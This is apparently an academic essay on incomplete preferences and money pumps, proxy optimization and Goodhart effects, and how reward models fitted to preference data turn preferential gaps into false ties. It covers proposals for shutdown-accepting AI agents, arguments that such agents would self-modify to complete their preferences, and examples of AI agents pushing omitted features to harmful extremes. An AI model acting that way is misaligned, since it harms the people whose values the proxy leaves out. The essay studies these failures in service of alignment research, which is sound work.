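Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that a sequence of choices can be irrational even when no single step is. He models a person with incomplete preferences as undecided between several complete rankings. One ranking supports the first swap and another supports the second, but on every ranking, making both swaps is worse than making neither. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the whole sequence can't guide the person, because she makes only one choice at a time.

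He concludes that she should follow a rule of precaution, under which she keeps (5, 0) and the pump fails. But the same caution makes her vulnerable to a four-stage forcing pump. At each of the first three stages, she can accept an option and stop, or refuse it and go on.

| Stage | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4.8, 0) | Stage 2 |
| 2 | (4.6, 0) | Stage 3 |
| 3 | (5, 3) | Stage 4 |
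| 4 | Chooses (5, 0) or (4.8, 3) | – |

She reasons backwards from stage 4, where she might choose either option because she prefers neither. Refusing at stage 3 could therefore leave her with (4.8, 3), which is worse than the (5, 3) on offer, and could not get her anything she prefers to (5, 3). So she would accept at stage 3. Stage 2 is then a choice between (4.6, 0) and (5, 3), which is a gap, so she might accept (4.6, 0). Refusing at stage 1 could therefore leave her with (4.6, 0), which is worse than the (4.8, 0) on offer, and could not get her anything she prefers to (4.8, 0). So she accepts (4.8, 0) at once, although she could have refused three times and chosen (5, 0).

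Gustafsson takes this to show that rationality requires complete preferences. The argument is valid, but it relies on about ten assumptions, and the ones behind her caution are open to doubt. She accepts a loss at stage 1 because she does not trust her own later choices. If she can plan to refuse three times and then take (5, 0), she has no reason to accept that loss.

Gustafsson considers a similar objection from someone who is certain that she will break future ties in a particular way. He answers that his argument does not depend on what she believes about her later choices, and that if she thinks her tie-breaking rule makes it irrational to choose otherwise later, she is rejecting decision-tree separability. He is right about that, but a defender of incomplete preferences should disagree with him about separability itself. Separability is most convincing when a person prefers one of the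 remaining options, because letting an option she can no longer choose influence her would then mean acting against that preference. When there is a gap between the remaining options, she has no such preference, so something else has to settle her choice. An earlier plan seems at least as good a way to settle it as a coin toss.

A successful argument that preferences are complete would not solve the planner's problem either. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it has never stored. If he is right, the resident should be able to reach some weight for ultraviolet light, but the argument gives no reason to favour zero over 0.3 or −0.3.

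### The cost of refusing

The status-quo rule prevents the loss without requiring foresight or memory, since it accepts a swap only if every admissible utility favours it. But it can also block a gain when the offers are reversed. Suppose the person holds (4.6, 0) and can swap it for (4.8, 3), and then (4.8, 3) for (5, 0). Together the swaps gain 0.4 units at every weight, but the admissible utilities disagree about each swap taken alone. She therefore refuses the first and never gets the chance to make the second.

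Wentworth and Lorell's post *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) uses missed gains of this kind to argue against incomplete preferences. It responds to a proposal by Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, to use preferential gaps in designing AI agents that accept being shut down. Wentworth had earlier argued that a system with incomplete preferences need not be doing anything wrong. He credits Nate Soares with changing his mind.

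In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get chance offers to swap their current pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of these. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. This veto rule is the status-quo rule with two people in place of the two extreme weights.

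John and David could agree to give up these vetoes before any offers arrive. Suppose, to simplify the example, that half the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy equally often, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. Without them, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni equally often, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5.

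The agreement can fail if one kind of offer is more common. For example, if the pair start with anchovy three times in four, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize the contract. In this case, John gives up his veto with certainty, and David gives up his with probability one third. As under the vetoes, the pair end up with anchovy three times in four, but the rest of the time they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. This raises John's average from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

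The post generalizes the trick to any system whose preferences are strongly incomplete, meaning that it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. This is also the pattern used in the small-improvement test. Such a system can fill in its missing preferences at random so that it gets C as often as before and sometimes gets B instead of A. If the pattern never occurs, a single utility function can represent the preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them through contracts, commitments or self-modification.

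They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and discuss several weak points. John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they also planned ahead while trading, they might accept mushroom in the hope of trading it to a vegetarian for sausage. If they disagreed about which offers were likely, there might be no probabilities that both found attractive, although they could then try to bet with each other.

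### Choosing between plans

Thornley replied that the argument depends on a short-sighted way of choosing. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* identifies two assumptions in it, that the agent considers only the next swap and that it keeps its current option unless it prefers the new one. An agent can have incomplete preferences without satisfying either assumption. If someone holding (4.6, 0) knows that she can reach (5, 0), she can compare the two directly and see that staying is worse.

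In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley describes a simple rule that protects against losses, which is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. A person who follows it and gives up (5, 0) for (4.8, 3) will then refuse (4.6, 0). But the rule covers only options already turned down. Someone who starts with (4.6, 0) and refuses the first swap has never turned down (5, 0), so she can miss the gain without breaking the rule.

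Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, is also forward-looking. It builds on the strong maximality described earlier, which starts by removing every option the person likes less than another. At each choice, she applies this test to all the plans still open to her. If several pass, she drops any that she had already ruled out in favour of one that is still acceptable. Her earlier comparisons only decide between plans she now likes equally or cannot rank, so the rule never requires her to choose something she now likes less.

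When the offers lead down from (5, 0), she can plan at the start to keep it, to stop at (4.8, 3) or to go on to (4.6, 0). She rules out the last plan because it is worse than keeping (5, 0), but she may still take the first swap. If she does, comparing only her remaining options would allow her to move to (4.6, 0). She stops at (4.8, 3) instead, because she has already ruled out going on and has not ruled out stopping. When the offers are reversed, she rules out staying at (4.6, 0) from the start, so she accepts the first swap and may then either stop or take (5, 0).

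The policies differ as follows, assuming that each person knows both offers in advance but uses that knowledge only if her policy requires it.

| Policy | Starting from (5, 0) | Starting from (4.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Take or refuse any swap across a gap | Any of the three options | Any of the three options |
| Status-quo rule | (5, 0) | (4.6, 0) |
| Fixed weight of zero | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Never choose worse than what you turned down | (5, 0) or (4.8, 3) | Any of the three options |
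| Dynamic Strong Maximality | (5, 0) or (4.8, 3) | (5, 0) or (4.8, 3) |

The rule also protects the chooser from Gustafsson's four-stage pump. Of the five final options, only (5, 0) and (5, 3) are no worse than any other, so she refuses the first two offers. If she then refuses (5, 3), she takes (5, 0) at stage 4, because she has already ruled out (4.8, 3). Gustafsson would object that (5, 3) is no longer available by then and should not influence her. The chooser can answer that she has no preference between the two remaining options and is using the lost one only to choose between them.

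### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His results require only Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity that rules out any cycle of weak preferences containing a strict one. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) showed that strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences meet this condition.

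When outcomes are certain, even a short-sighted agent that meets this condition cannot be caught by a forcing pump. It can still be caught by a non-forcing one, and Petersen proves that Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents this. The proof covers agents that choose the best plan again at each step. Any plan acceptable at the start remains acceptable later, and any continuation acceptable later would have been acceptable at the start. The result extends to uncertain outcomes if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

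An agent can drop that last restriction if it predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them (backward induction). This matters, for instance, when someone predicts the agent's plan and acts on the prediction. But Petersen (2024) states in the abstract of an Oxford talk that combining ordinary maximality with backward induction does not guarantee consistency over time, even when preferences contain no cycles. An agent that commits to its original plan avoids this problem, but it may later have to act against its preferences.

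Petersen assumes precise probabilities and preferences that stay the same. His first set of results also assumes the agent knows the possible sequences of choices. Wentworth doubted that decision trees are a good model of an agent's environment. Petersen replied that his proofs set no limit on a tree's size or complexity, but an agent still has to represent its choices well enough to compare plans. Petersen lists a paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

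Other philosophers defend incomplete preferences in a similar way. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a puzzle about a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. He thinks the relation between what a person prefers and what she may rationally do is less simple than philosophers usually assume. *Bracketing Cluelessness* defends two ethical theories for people who cannot tell which of their actions has the better consequences overall. These theories can rank options in cycles, so critics can object that they recommend giving up value for nothing in return. The paper responds by extending the theories from single choices to sequences of choices.

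### Do the gaps survive?

An agent that avoids all losses might end up behaving as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and argues that it does not arise when the agent knows its decision tree. The rule leaves several plans acceptable at the start, and following one of them does not make the others unacceptable in retrospect. If someone chooses B when offered A, A+ and B, we can't infer that she prefers B to A+, because she might take A+ if offered the same three options again.

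Wentworth was not persuaded. He reads the rule as completing the agent's preferences all at once, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as though its preferences were complete. There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. If a person may randomize between plans, any plan that no other plan beats at every admissible weight is best at one or more of those weights. An observer watching her carry out one plan can therefore always find some complete ranking that explains it.

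Petersen and Wentworth disagree largely about what counts as having a gap. Petersen asks which plans the agent could acceptably have chosen, while Wentworth asks how the agent behaves after choosing. Petersen's question is more useful for predicting what the unsettled person would do if she faced the choice again, since a single weight would wrongly rule out choices she might make. But a resident whose council has just installed ultraviolet lamps has to live with that plan, and it helps her little that another was equally acceptable.

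Another commenter pointed out that a future option can force a step across a gap. In the reversed example, the person has to give up (4.6, 0) for (4.8, 3) because she can reach (5, 0) only through it, although she does not prefer (4.8, 3) to what she has. Petersen replies that she still has a free choice between the two acceptable final options. That reply works only if the final option is all that matters. If ultraviolet light does damage during the weeks when z is 3, those weeks belong in the description of the outcome, and the route to (5, 0) may no longer be a sure gain.

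### When new options appear

The argument about acceptable plans does not directly apply to an agent that discovers options it had never considered. Petersen handles this case with an extended rule that also forbids choosing something if the agent knew it could have had something better before.

A rule against choosing anything worse than an option already given up can make a person act as if she had filled a gap in her preferences. Suppose she gives up (5, 0) for (5, 4), thinking this is her last choice. She then learns of an unforeseen option to swap (5, 4) for (4.9, 0). She has no preference between these two, but (4.9, 0) is worse than the (5, 0) she gave up, so she must keep (5, 4), as if she preferred it. If she had never been offered (5, 0), she could have chosen either.

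Petersen shows that such effects have limits. For decision trees without chance events, he proves three results.

If the agent discovers new choices but no new final options, it can still choose any option that was acceptable at the start, and its preferences do not become complete.

Even if new final options appear, an agent with transitive preferences can still choose freely among any available options that are not ranked against each other and are not worse than any other option.

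The third result applies when the options divide into groups such that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two in different groups. The number of options open to free choice is then always at least the number of groups, because the best option in each group remains open.

In the running example, with weights limited to the range from −1 to 1, the options do not divide into such groups. The unsettled person prefers (16, 10) to both (5, 0) and (5, 4), but cannot rank those two against each other. If her weight could be any number, she could compare only options with the same level of z, and each level would form a group. Given (5, 0), (4.6, 0), (4.8, 3), (4.7, 3) and (6, 10), she would always keep a free choice between (5, 0), (4.8, 3) and (6, 10). So the tidy bound holds when she will make no trade-offs between levels of z. In the ordinary version of the example,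 she has to rely on the result about options that are mutually unranked and not worse than any other.

The results also concern new options, whereas an unfamiliar feature can reveal differences between old options that had looked the same. Suppose a person turned down an option that she knew only as "five units" and then learns about z. To follow the rule, she has to know whether she turned down (5, 0) or (5, 8). If she took (5, 4) and someone now offers her (4.9, 0), she may accept only if she turned down (5, 8), because the new option is worse than (5, 0) but she has no preference between it and (5, 8). If nobody measured z at the time, she may have no way to find out which one she turned down.

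### Planning and remembering

Avoiding these losses and missed gains therefore takes either a settled weight or some planning and record-keeping. An unsettled person can avoid the loss in the opening example by remembering what she has turned down, but she must also look ahead to be sure of the gain when the offers go in the opposite direction. Looking ahead without remembering is not enough either, because she could plan to stop at (4.8, 3), compare her options afresh when she got there, and move on to (4.6, 0).

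An organization can fail on both counts more easily than a person. Suppose one council officer accepts the move from (5, 0) to (4.8, 3), and a successor, who knows only the present state, accepts the move to (4.6, 0). Neither has broken any rule about single choices, but together they have lost 0.4 units of the familiar benefit and gained nothing in z. A written record would prevent this loss if it included z. If the record listed only the familiar benefit, the successor might treat the feature as if it had zero weight and refuse anything below 5 units, including (4.9, 8), which is at least as good as (5, 0) at some weights.

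A planner could avoid all this work by fixing a weight on the person's behalf. Any admissible weight would keep him from trading her into a sure loss, and zero is the easiest to use because he can then ignore z. But consistency is no evidence that he has chosen the right weight, and with a weight of zero he would still swap (5, 0) for (6, 10).

Dynamic Strong Maximality would not prevent that move either. The planner could go from (5, 0) to (5.1, 1), then to (5.2, 2), and so on up to (6, 10). Each step adds 0.1 units of x and one unit of z, and the options before and after it are unranked. The first and last options are also unranked, so the sequence contains no sure loss for the rule to exclude. But if w is −1, the person's score falls by 0.9 at every step, from 5 to −4.

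## What optimization does to features given zero weight

A planner who gives z zero weight would move from (5, 0) to (6, 10) all at once rather than in ten small steps, because he counts the move only as a gain of one unit of x. He would also raise z past 10 if that gained him more x.

Let z now range from −R to R, with the familiar benefit still at x = 5 + 0.1|z|. A planner who maximizes x alone picks one end of the range. Say he picks z = R. He gains 0.1R units of x, and the person's score becomes

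5 + (0.1 + w)R.

At the least favourable admissible weight, w = −1, this is 5 − 0.9R.

| R | Gain in x | Worst admissible score | Best admissible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 | −4 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | −85 | 115 |

For every R, the move makes the person worse off if w is below −0.1 and better off if w is above it. If the move is a mistake, a planner with ten times the power to move z therefore does ten times the harm.

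He would still choose z = 100 if x rose by only a thousandth of a unit for each unit of z. This would gain 0.1 units of x but could leave the person worse off by 99.9. The unsettled person would prefer the move only if x rose by more than one unit for each unit of z.

Here, an optimizer is any person, organization or program that searches for the option that scores highest on some objective. Its objective is a proxy objective if it may leave out features that people care about. The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Neth connects such cases with Goodhart's law, the saying in economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schools judged by test scores,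 for example, may neglect the parts of education that the tests leave out.

### A model of omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives conditions under which leaving features out of an objective is certain to be harmful. In its model, L features (the paper's "attributes") describe the state of the world, and a person's utility U rises strictly with each of them. Because resources are limited, a state is feasible only if its cost C, which also rises strictly with each feature, is at most zero. Each feature also has a lower bound.

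The person gives an AI agent a proxy objective that rises with some of the features and leaves out at least one. The agent then gradually changes the state, always keeping it feasible, until the proxy score approaches its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose an omitted feature ended up above its lower bound. The agent could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score, then spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes, which would raise the score. So the supposed final state did not have the highest score.

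Neth points out that this argument does not depend on any assumption about what the person values. It therefore cannot show that the result is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that the result may not even be suboptimal.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the agent will eventually reduce the person's utility to u or below, however low u is. The first is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. The second is that, for every u, the states that satisfy the cost constraint and have a utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the cost constraint or has utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is necessary as well as sufficient for a guarantee that covers every proxy objective of this kind.

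The proof extends the earlier argument. By compactness, one of the states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted feature slightly further and use the freed resources to raise an included one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. Any agent that pushes its proxy score that high therefore ends up with utility below u. The agent cannot lower an omitted feature that is already at its lower bound, so the theorem requires that the feature have room to fall.

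Compactness often comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by what it adds to the cost function. If every feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature grows, and two technical conditions hold, the set is compact. Each further unit of an included feature then adds less and less, while the omitted features given up for it become increasingly valuable by comparison.

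### Recommending content

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that chooses what to show people online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of these four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

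Suppose no feature can fall below zero. The best state has 5 units of each feature, for a total of 20. An agent that maximizes revenue plus quality ends with about 7.07 units of each and none of the other two features, for a total of about 14.1. Including more features in the objective reduces the loss. The total is 10 when the agent maximizes one feature and about 17.3 when it maximizes the sum of three.

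The harm may appear only later. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the agent lowers them together as it raises revenue and quality together.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy score and total utility rise together. Later utility falls, and gaining the last 0.14 units of proxy score lowers it by nearly 1.9 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and report that utility eventually drops below its starting level whichever pair of features the designers include.

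In this version the loss stops at a total of 14.14, so the example illustrates Theorem 1 better than the unlimited losses of Theorem 2. (The lower bound of zero matters here. A sum of squares rises with a feature only while the feature is positive, whereas the theorems assume that cost always does.)

### Omitted value and unsettled value

The person in this model has complete preferences and wants more of every omitted feature. The designers know that community well-being is good but leave it out because they cannot measure it. Nobody yet knows, however, whether the resident will come to regard ultraviolet light as good, bad or neither. The theorems are about omission and apply only in part to a person with a set of admissible utilities.

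Theorem 1 applies unchanged because it requires no assumption about U. If an omitted feature uses resources that could increase the proxy objective, the agent drives that feature to its lower bound, whatever weight the person would give it.

Theorem 2 applies separately to each admissible utility that meets its conditions. Someone like Mira is sure that every feature is good but unsure how much of one to give up for another, so all her admissible utilities rise with every feature. If each utility satisfies compactness and an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimization eventually makes her worse off according to all of them, so she prefers the state she started from. If she has finitely many admissible utilities, some lower bound is low enough for all of them, but if she has infinitely many, there may be no such bound.

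If the person does not know whether more of the feature is better or worse, the theorem does not cover all her admissible utilities, because utility does not rise with a feature whose weight is zero or negative. Suppose the designers give revenue, quality and well-being a weight of one each but have no settled view on diversity, so its weight w can be anything from −1 to 1. They start with 5 units of each feature, which scores 15 + 5w, or between 10 and 20. An agent that maximizes the other three features ends with about 5.77 units of each and no diversity, which scores 17.3 whatever the value of w.

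The result is better than the starting point if w is below about 0.46 and worse if w is above it. The agent has removed all the diversity, yet the designers have no preference between the starting point and the result. The two are separated by a preferential gap, as were the planner's options when he swapped (5, 0) for (6, 10).

### When the end is worse than the start

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. In his example, utility is the sum of two features a and b, neither of which can be negative, and a state is feasible if 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 units of each. An agent that maximizes a alone ends near (4.25, 0), where utility is 4.25. This is worse than starting at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4.

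Compactness is too weak a condition to distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one, because it holds in both. The theorem guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, and here b cannot fall below zero.

Compactness is also too strong, because no utility function with a lower bound can satisfy it. With such a function, every state that meets the cost constraint counts for a low enough u, and those states extend without limit. Neth shows how odd this is by compressing the same utilities into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two states. Compactness now fails, but the agent acts exactly as before and the person ranks the results the same way.

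Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state that is best for the person has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. An agent that drives all the omitted features to their lower bounds then cannot reach a best state. Actual Balance, the stronger condition, holds if some omitted feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start. Such an agent must then leave the person worse off than if it had done nothing. In Neth's example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

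Actual Balance depends only on how the person ranks states, and Neth remarks that the ranking need not be complete, so it is useful when preferences are unsettled. Suppose the designers, after thinking about diversity, put its weight between 0.5 and 1. Their starting point scores at least 17.5, and no feasible state without diversity scores more than 17.3. They can be certain that leaving diversity out will eventually harm them, even without knowing its exact weight. If the weight could be anywhere from −1 to 1, they could not be certain, because Actual Balance fails at every weight below about 0.46.

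Neth also measures how much the person loses by comparing the final state with the best feasible one. When the designers leave out both diversity and well-being, the loss is about 5.9 units, so they should be willing to sacrifice up to that much to find out the full total and maximize it. If they leave out only diversity, the loss is 2.7 units when diversity has a weight of 1 and nothing when its weight is zero or below. Until they settle that weight, they also have no settled view on how much to give up to include diversity.

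These results describe where optimization ends up, but not how fast it gets there. An agent might improve matters for a long time before it does any harm, and a planner who stopped it or changed its objective early enough might never see the harm.

### Objectives that are nearly right

A proxy objective can also be wrong without omitting anything. Neth mentions objectives that include every feature but combine them too simply, and objectives based on something that is only correlated with what people value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a measure and a target have risen together in the cases observed so far, maximizing the measure may not maximize the target.

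*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses three models to study how closely an objective would have to match people's values to be safe. In the simplest, there are finitely many states, and people and an AI agent each rate every state from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the two sets of ratings differ on at most a fraction β of the states. The agent's ratings count as catastrophic if, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization, the expected human rating falls to that of the worst state as the agent's power increases without limit.

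Cross and colleagues prove that if people do not rate all states equally and rate none at a perfect 1, catastrophic ratings can satisfy the guarantee if and only if β permits a single disagreement. The proof is to copy the human ratings but give the worst state a 1. If people rate some states at 1 and use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic agent has to disagree with them about all of those states and one more, so a somewhat looser guarantee is enough to allow catastrophic ratings.

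In one example, two trains are approaching a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight. A turn causes delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | Human rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

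The agent is right about three of the four states. If all four are equally likely at first, one of the optimizers that Cross and colleagues describe gives each a probability proportional to eᵏᵍ, where g is the agent's rating of the state and k is the optimizer's power. The probability of a crash is 25% when k is 0, 70% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 50, while the average human rating falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to less than 0.01. Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, and a guarantee against every catastrophe would have to rule out even a single error among them.

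The second model has infinitely many states and ratings that vary continuously. Its guarantee allows small differences everywhere and larger ones only in a small fraction of cases. Some catastrophic set of ratings satisfies this guarantee, however strict it is. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very thin spike at the worst state. The spike hardly affects how often the two sets of ratings disagree, but it makes the worst state the highest-rated one an optimizer can find.

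They acknowledge that such a spike is not particularly natural. Their theorems show that catastrophic objectives exist but don't establish how likely training is to produce one. They cite evidence that machine-learning models tend towards simple functions, and they expect the most natural objectives to fit human values well when the guarantee is strong.

Zero weight on an unfamiliar feature is a more natural error than a spike. Suppose the person's true weight on z is −0.5 and the planner's objective is x alone. The two scores differ by half of |z|, so if |z| is below 0.2 in 99 of every 100 ordinary cases, they differ by less than 0.1 in those cases, and a test on ordinary cases would find almost nothing wrong. When the planner then uses the objective to choose z, he picks (6, 10), which scores 6 on his objective but is worth 1 to the person, who had 5 before. The objective is also simpler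 than the true one, so a preference for simple functions would favour the error.

In the third model, the agent's objective rises with every feature that people care about, and only the rates at which it trades one feature against another may be wrong. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant, and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them. The theorem is that, when the feasible states are bounded, every state in which no feature can increase without another decreasing is the best state under some objective of this kind. The outcome can therefore be as bad as the worst of those states, but no worse.

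In the content system, weighting a feature wrongly can do more damage than leaving features out. If the objective includes all four features but counts revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others, the agent ends with about 9.85 units of revenue and 0.99 of each other feature. The total is 12.8, lower than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving two features out.

For the same reason, a planner doesn't make the unsettled person safer by replacing a weight of zero with a best guess. The planner would still push z to one end of its range, as the comparison of choice rules showed.

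### When zero weight does no harm

Not every omission is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target, and that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. The planner can safely give a single feature zero weight in four main situations.

The feature might not trade off against the objective. On the earlier menu, the familiar benefit x was highest at z = 0, so maximizing x kept z at 0. But if x does not depend on z at all, every level of z has the same score. The planner then has no reason to prefer one level over another, and a change of supplier or a rounding error could determine which it chooses.

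A trade-off can also be harmless if the person would accept it herself. In another of Neth's examples, utility is a + 2b and the two features can add up to at most 5. If neither can be negative, an agent that maximizes b alone ends at a = 0 and b = 5, where utility is 10, the highest possible. The person does value a, but she would have chosen the same state because each unit of a she gives up allows one more unit of b, which is worth twice as much to her. A planner can rely on this only if he knows roughly what the omitted feature is worth, which he doesn't when its weight is unsettled.

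Or the planner may be unable to move the feature far. With R = 0.1, he gains a hundredth of a unit of x, and the unsettled person loses at most 0.09. A lamp whose glass blocks nearly all ultraviolet light might be an example. But R depends on who is choosing and with what tools. A change that is negligible in one street may not be if a manufacturer makes it in every lamp it sells. Neth similarly thinks that AI systems are especially exposed to proxy failure because developers often train them under heavy optimization pressure and may deploy them worldwide.

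Whether a feature trades off against the objective, and how far anyone can change it, are largely physical questions. As long as an engineer knows that ultraviolet light exists, she can find out whether brighter lamps emit more of it, and how much they could emit at most, before anyone has decided whether it matters.

Finally, the feature may really be irrelevant. If someone has thought about z and gives it no weight, moving to z = 100 gains her ten units with no loss, and a planner who kept z at 0 to be careful would waste all ten. Greater power to move the feature is then good for her. But the planner needs evidence that she is indifferent, and her silence about an unfamiliar feature provides hardly any.

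## How preference data turn gaps into ties

A planner who gives an unfamiliar feature zero weight has chosen that weight, but a machine-learning system can arrive at almost the same weight without anyone choosing it. Developers of AI systems often ask people which of two outputs is better, fit a scoring function called a reward model to the answers, and then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. If some of those people have no settled preference between two outputs, the reward model tends to give those outputs nearly equal scores.

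### From answers to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each option has a score r, and the probability that a person picks A over B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins about 95% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To fit the model, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

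Suppose the unsettled person compares A = (5, 0), B = (5, 4) and A+ = (5.1, 0), and sees each pair equally often. She picks A+ over A 95% of the time, and the other 5% are slips. She has no preference in the other two pairs and picks each option half the time. No three scores can reproduce these answers, because the even splits require all three scores to be equal.

The best fit is a compromise. By symmetry it puts B midway between the other two, at some distance d from each. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins also add up to its actual wins. A+ won 95% of one set of comparisons and 50% of another, so

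1 / (1 + exp(−2d)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 1.45,

which gives a d of about 0.66. The table compares the result with the fit for someone who is indifferent to z.

| Choice | Unsettled person | Best fit | Indifferent person | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% | 95% | 95% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% |

The fitted model weakens the one preference the unsettled person has and adds two she does not have. If the reward is linear in x and z, B is worth 5.05 units of the familiar benefit, halfway between A and A+, which implies a near-zero weight of 0.0125 on z. The model predicts that she would pick (6, 10) over (5, 0) more than 99.999% of the time, although she has no preference between them. A system that maximizes this reward would push z to the end of its range for a little more x, just as the planner did.

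The poor fit is a clue that something is wrong. With about twenty answers to each question, a standard statistical test would usually reject the fitted scores. But if each option appears in only one comparison, a flexible enough model can fit any set of answers, so the problem no longer shows up as poor fit.

### What people are allowed to answer

A person who has no preference does not have to pick at random if the form has another option. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games. They could say that one clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as an even split between the clips and left pairs that the contractors could not compare out of the database.

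If P is the predicted probability that the first clip wins, an even split adds

−½ log P − ½ log(1 − P)

to the quantity that the fitting process minimizes. This is smallest when P is one half, so the split pulls the two scores together. A person who picks at random has the same effect on average. Someone with a preferential gap therefore trains the model to treat the options as equal, whether she has to choose or presses "equally good" for want of a better button.

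Leaving the pair out avoids recording a false tie, but the model must still give both options a score. Christiano and colleagues also penalized large parameters, a common way to stop a model from fitting noise. Suppose the unsettled person calls B incomparable with both A and A+, so the data contain only her preference for A+ over A. In a linear model, the data then don't constrain the weight of z, so the penalty sets it to exactly zero. A neural network may treat z less predictably.

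The same experiments used several reward predictors and asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. If a pair is dropped because a person cannot compare it, the predictors still disagree, so the method may keep selecting similar pairs. The final reward is an average over the predictors, so the system being trained gets no information about their disagreement.

Some later work allows fewer answers to each comparison. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) follows the 2017 method closely but accepts only "better", "worse" and "equal". *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stores each comparison of whole sequences of behaviour as a winner and a loser, so it cannot record even a tie.

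Other formats allow more answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes one in which a person can keep both options when neither is better. Its method assumes that no two options have exactly the same utility, so it treats "both" as a conflict between several utility functions. It could therefore record a tie as a small gap, at least until the person compares an improved version of one option with the other. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies a format with separate answers for indifference and conflict.

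| Answers allowed | Record of a tie | Record of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | An arbitrary winner | An arbitrary winner |
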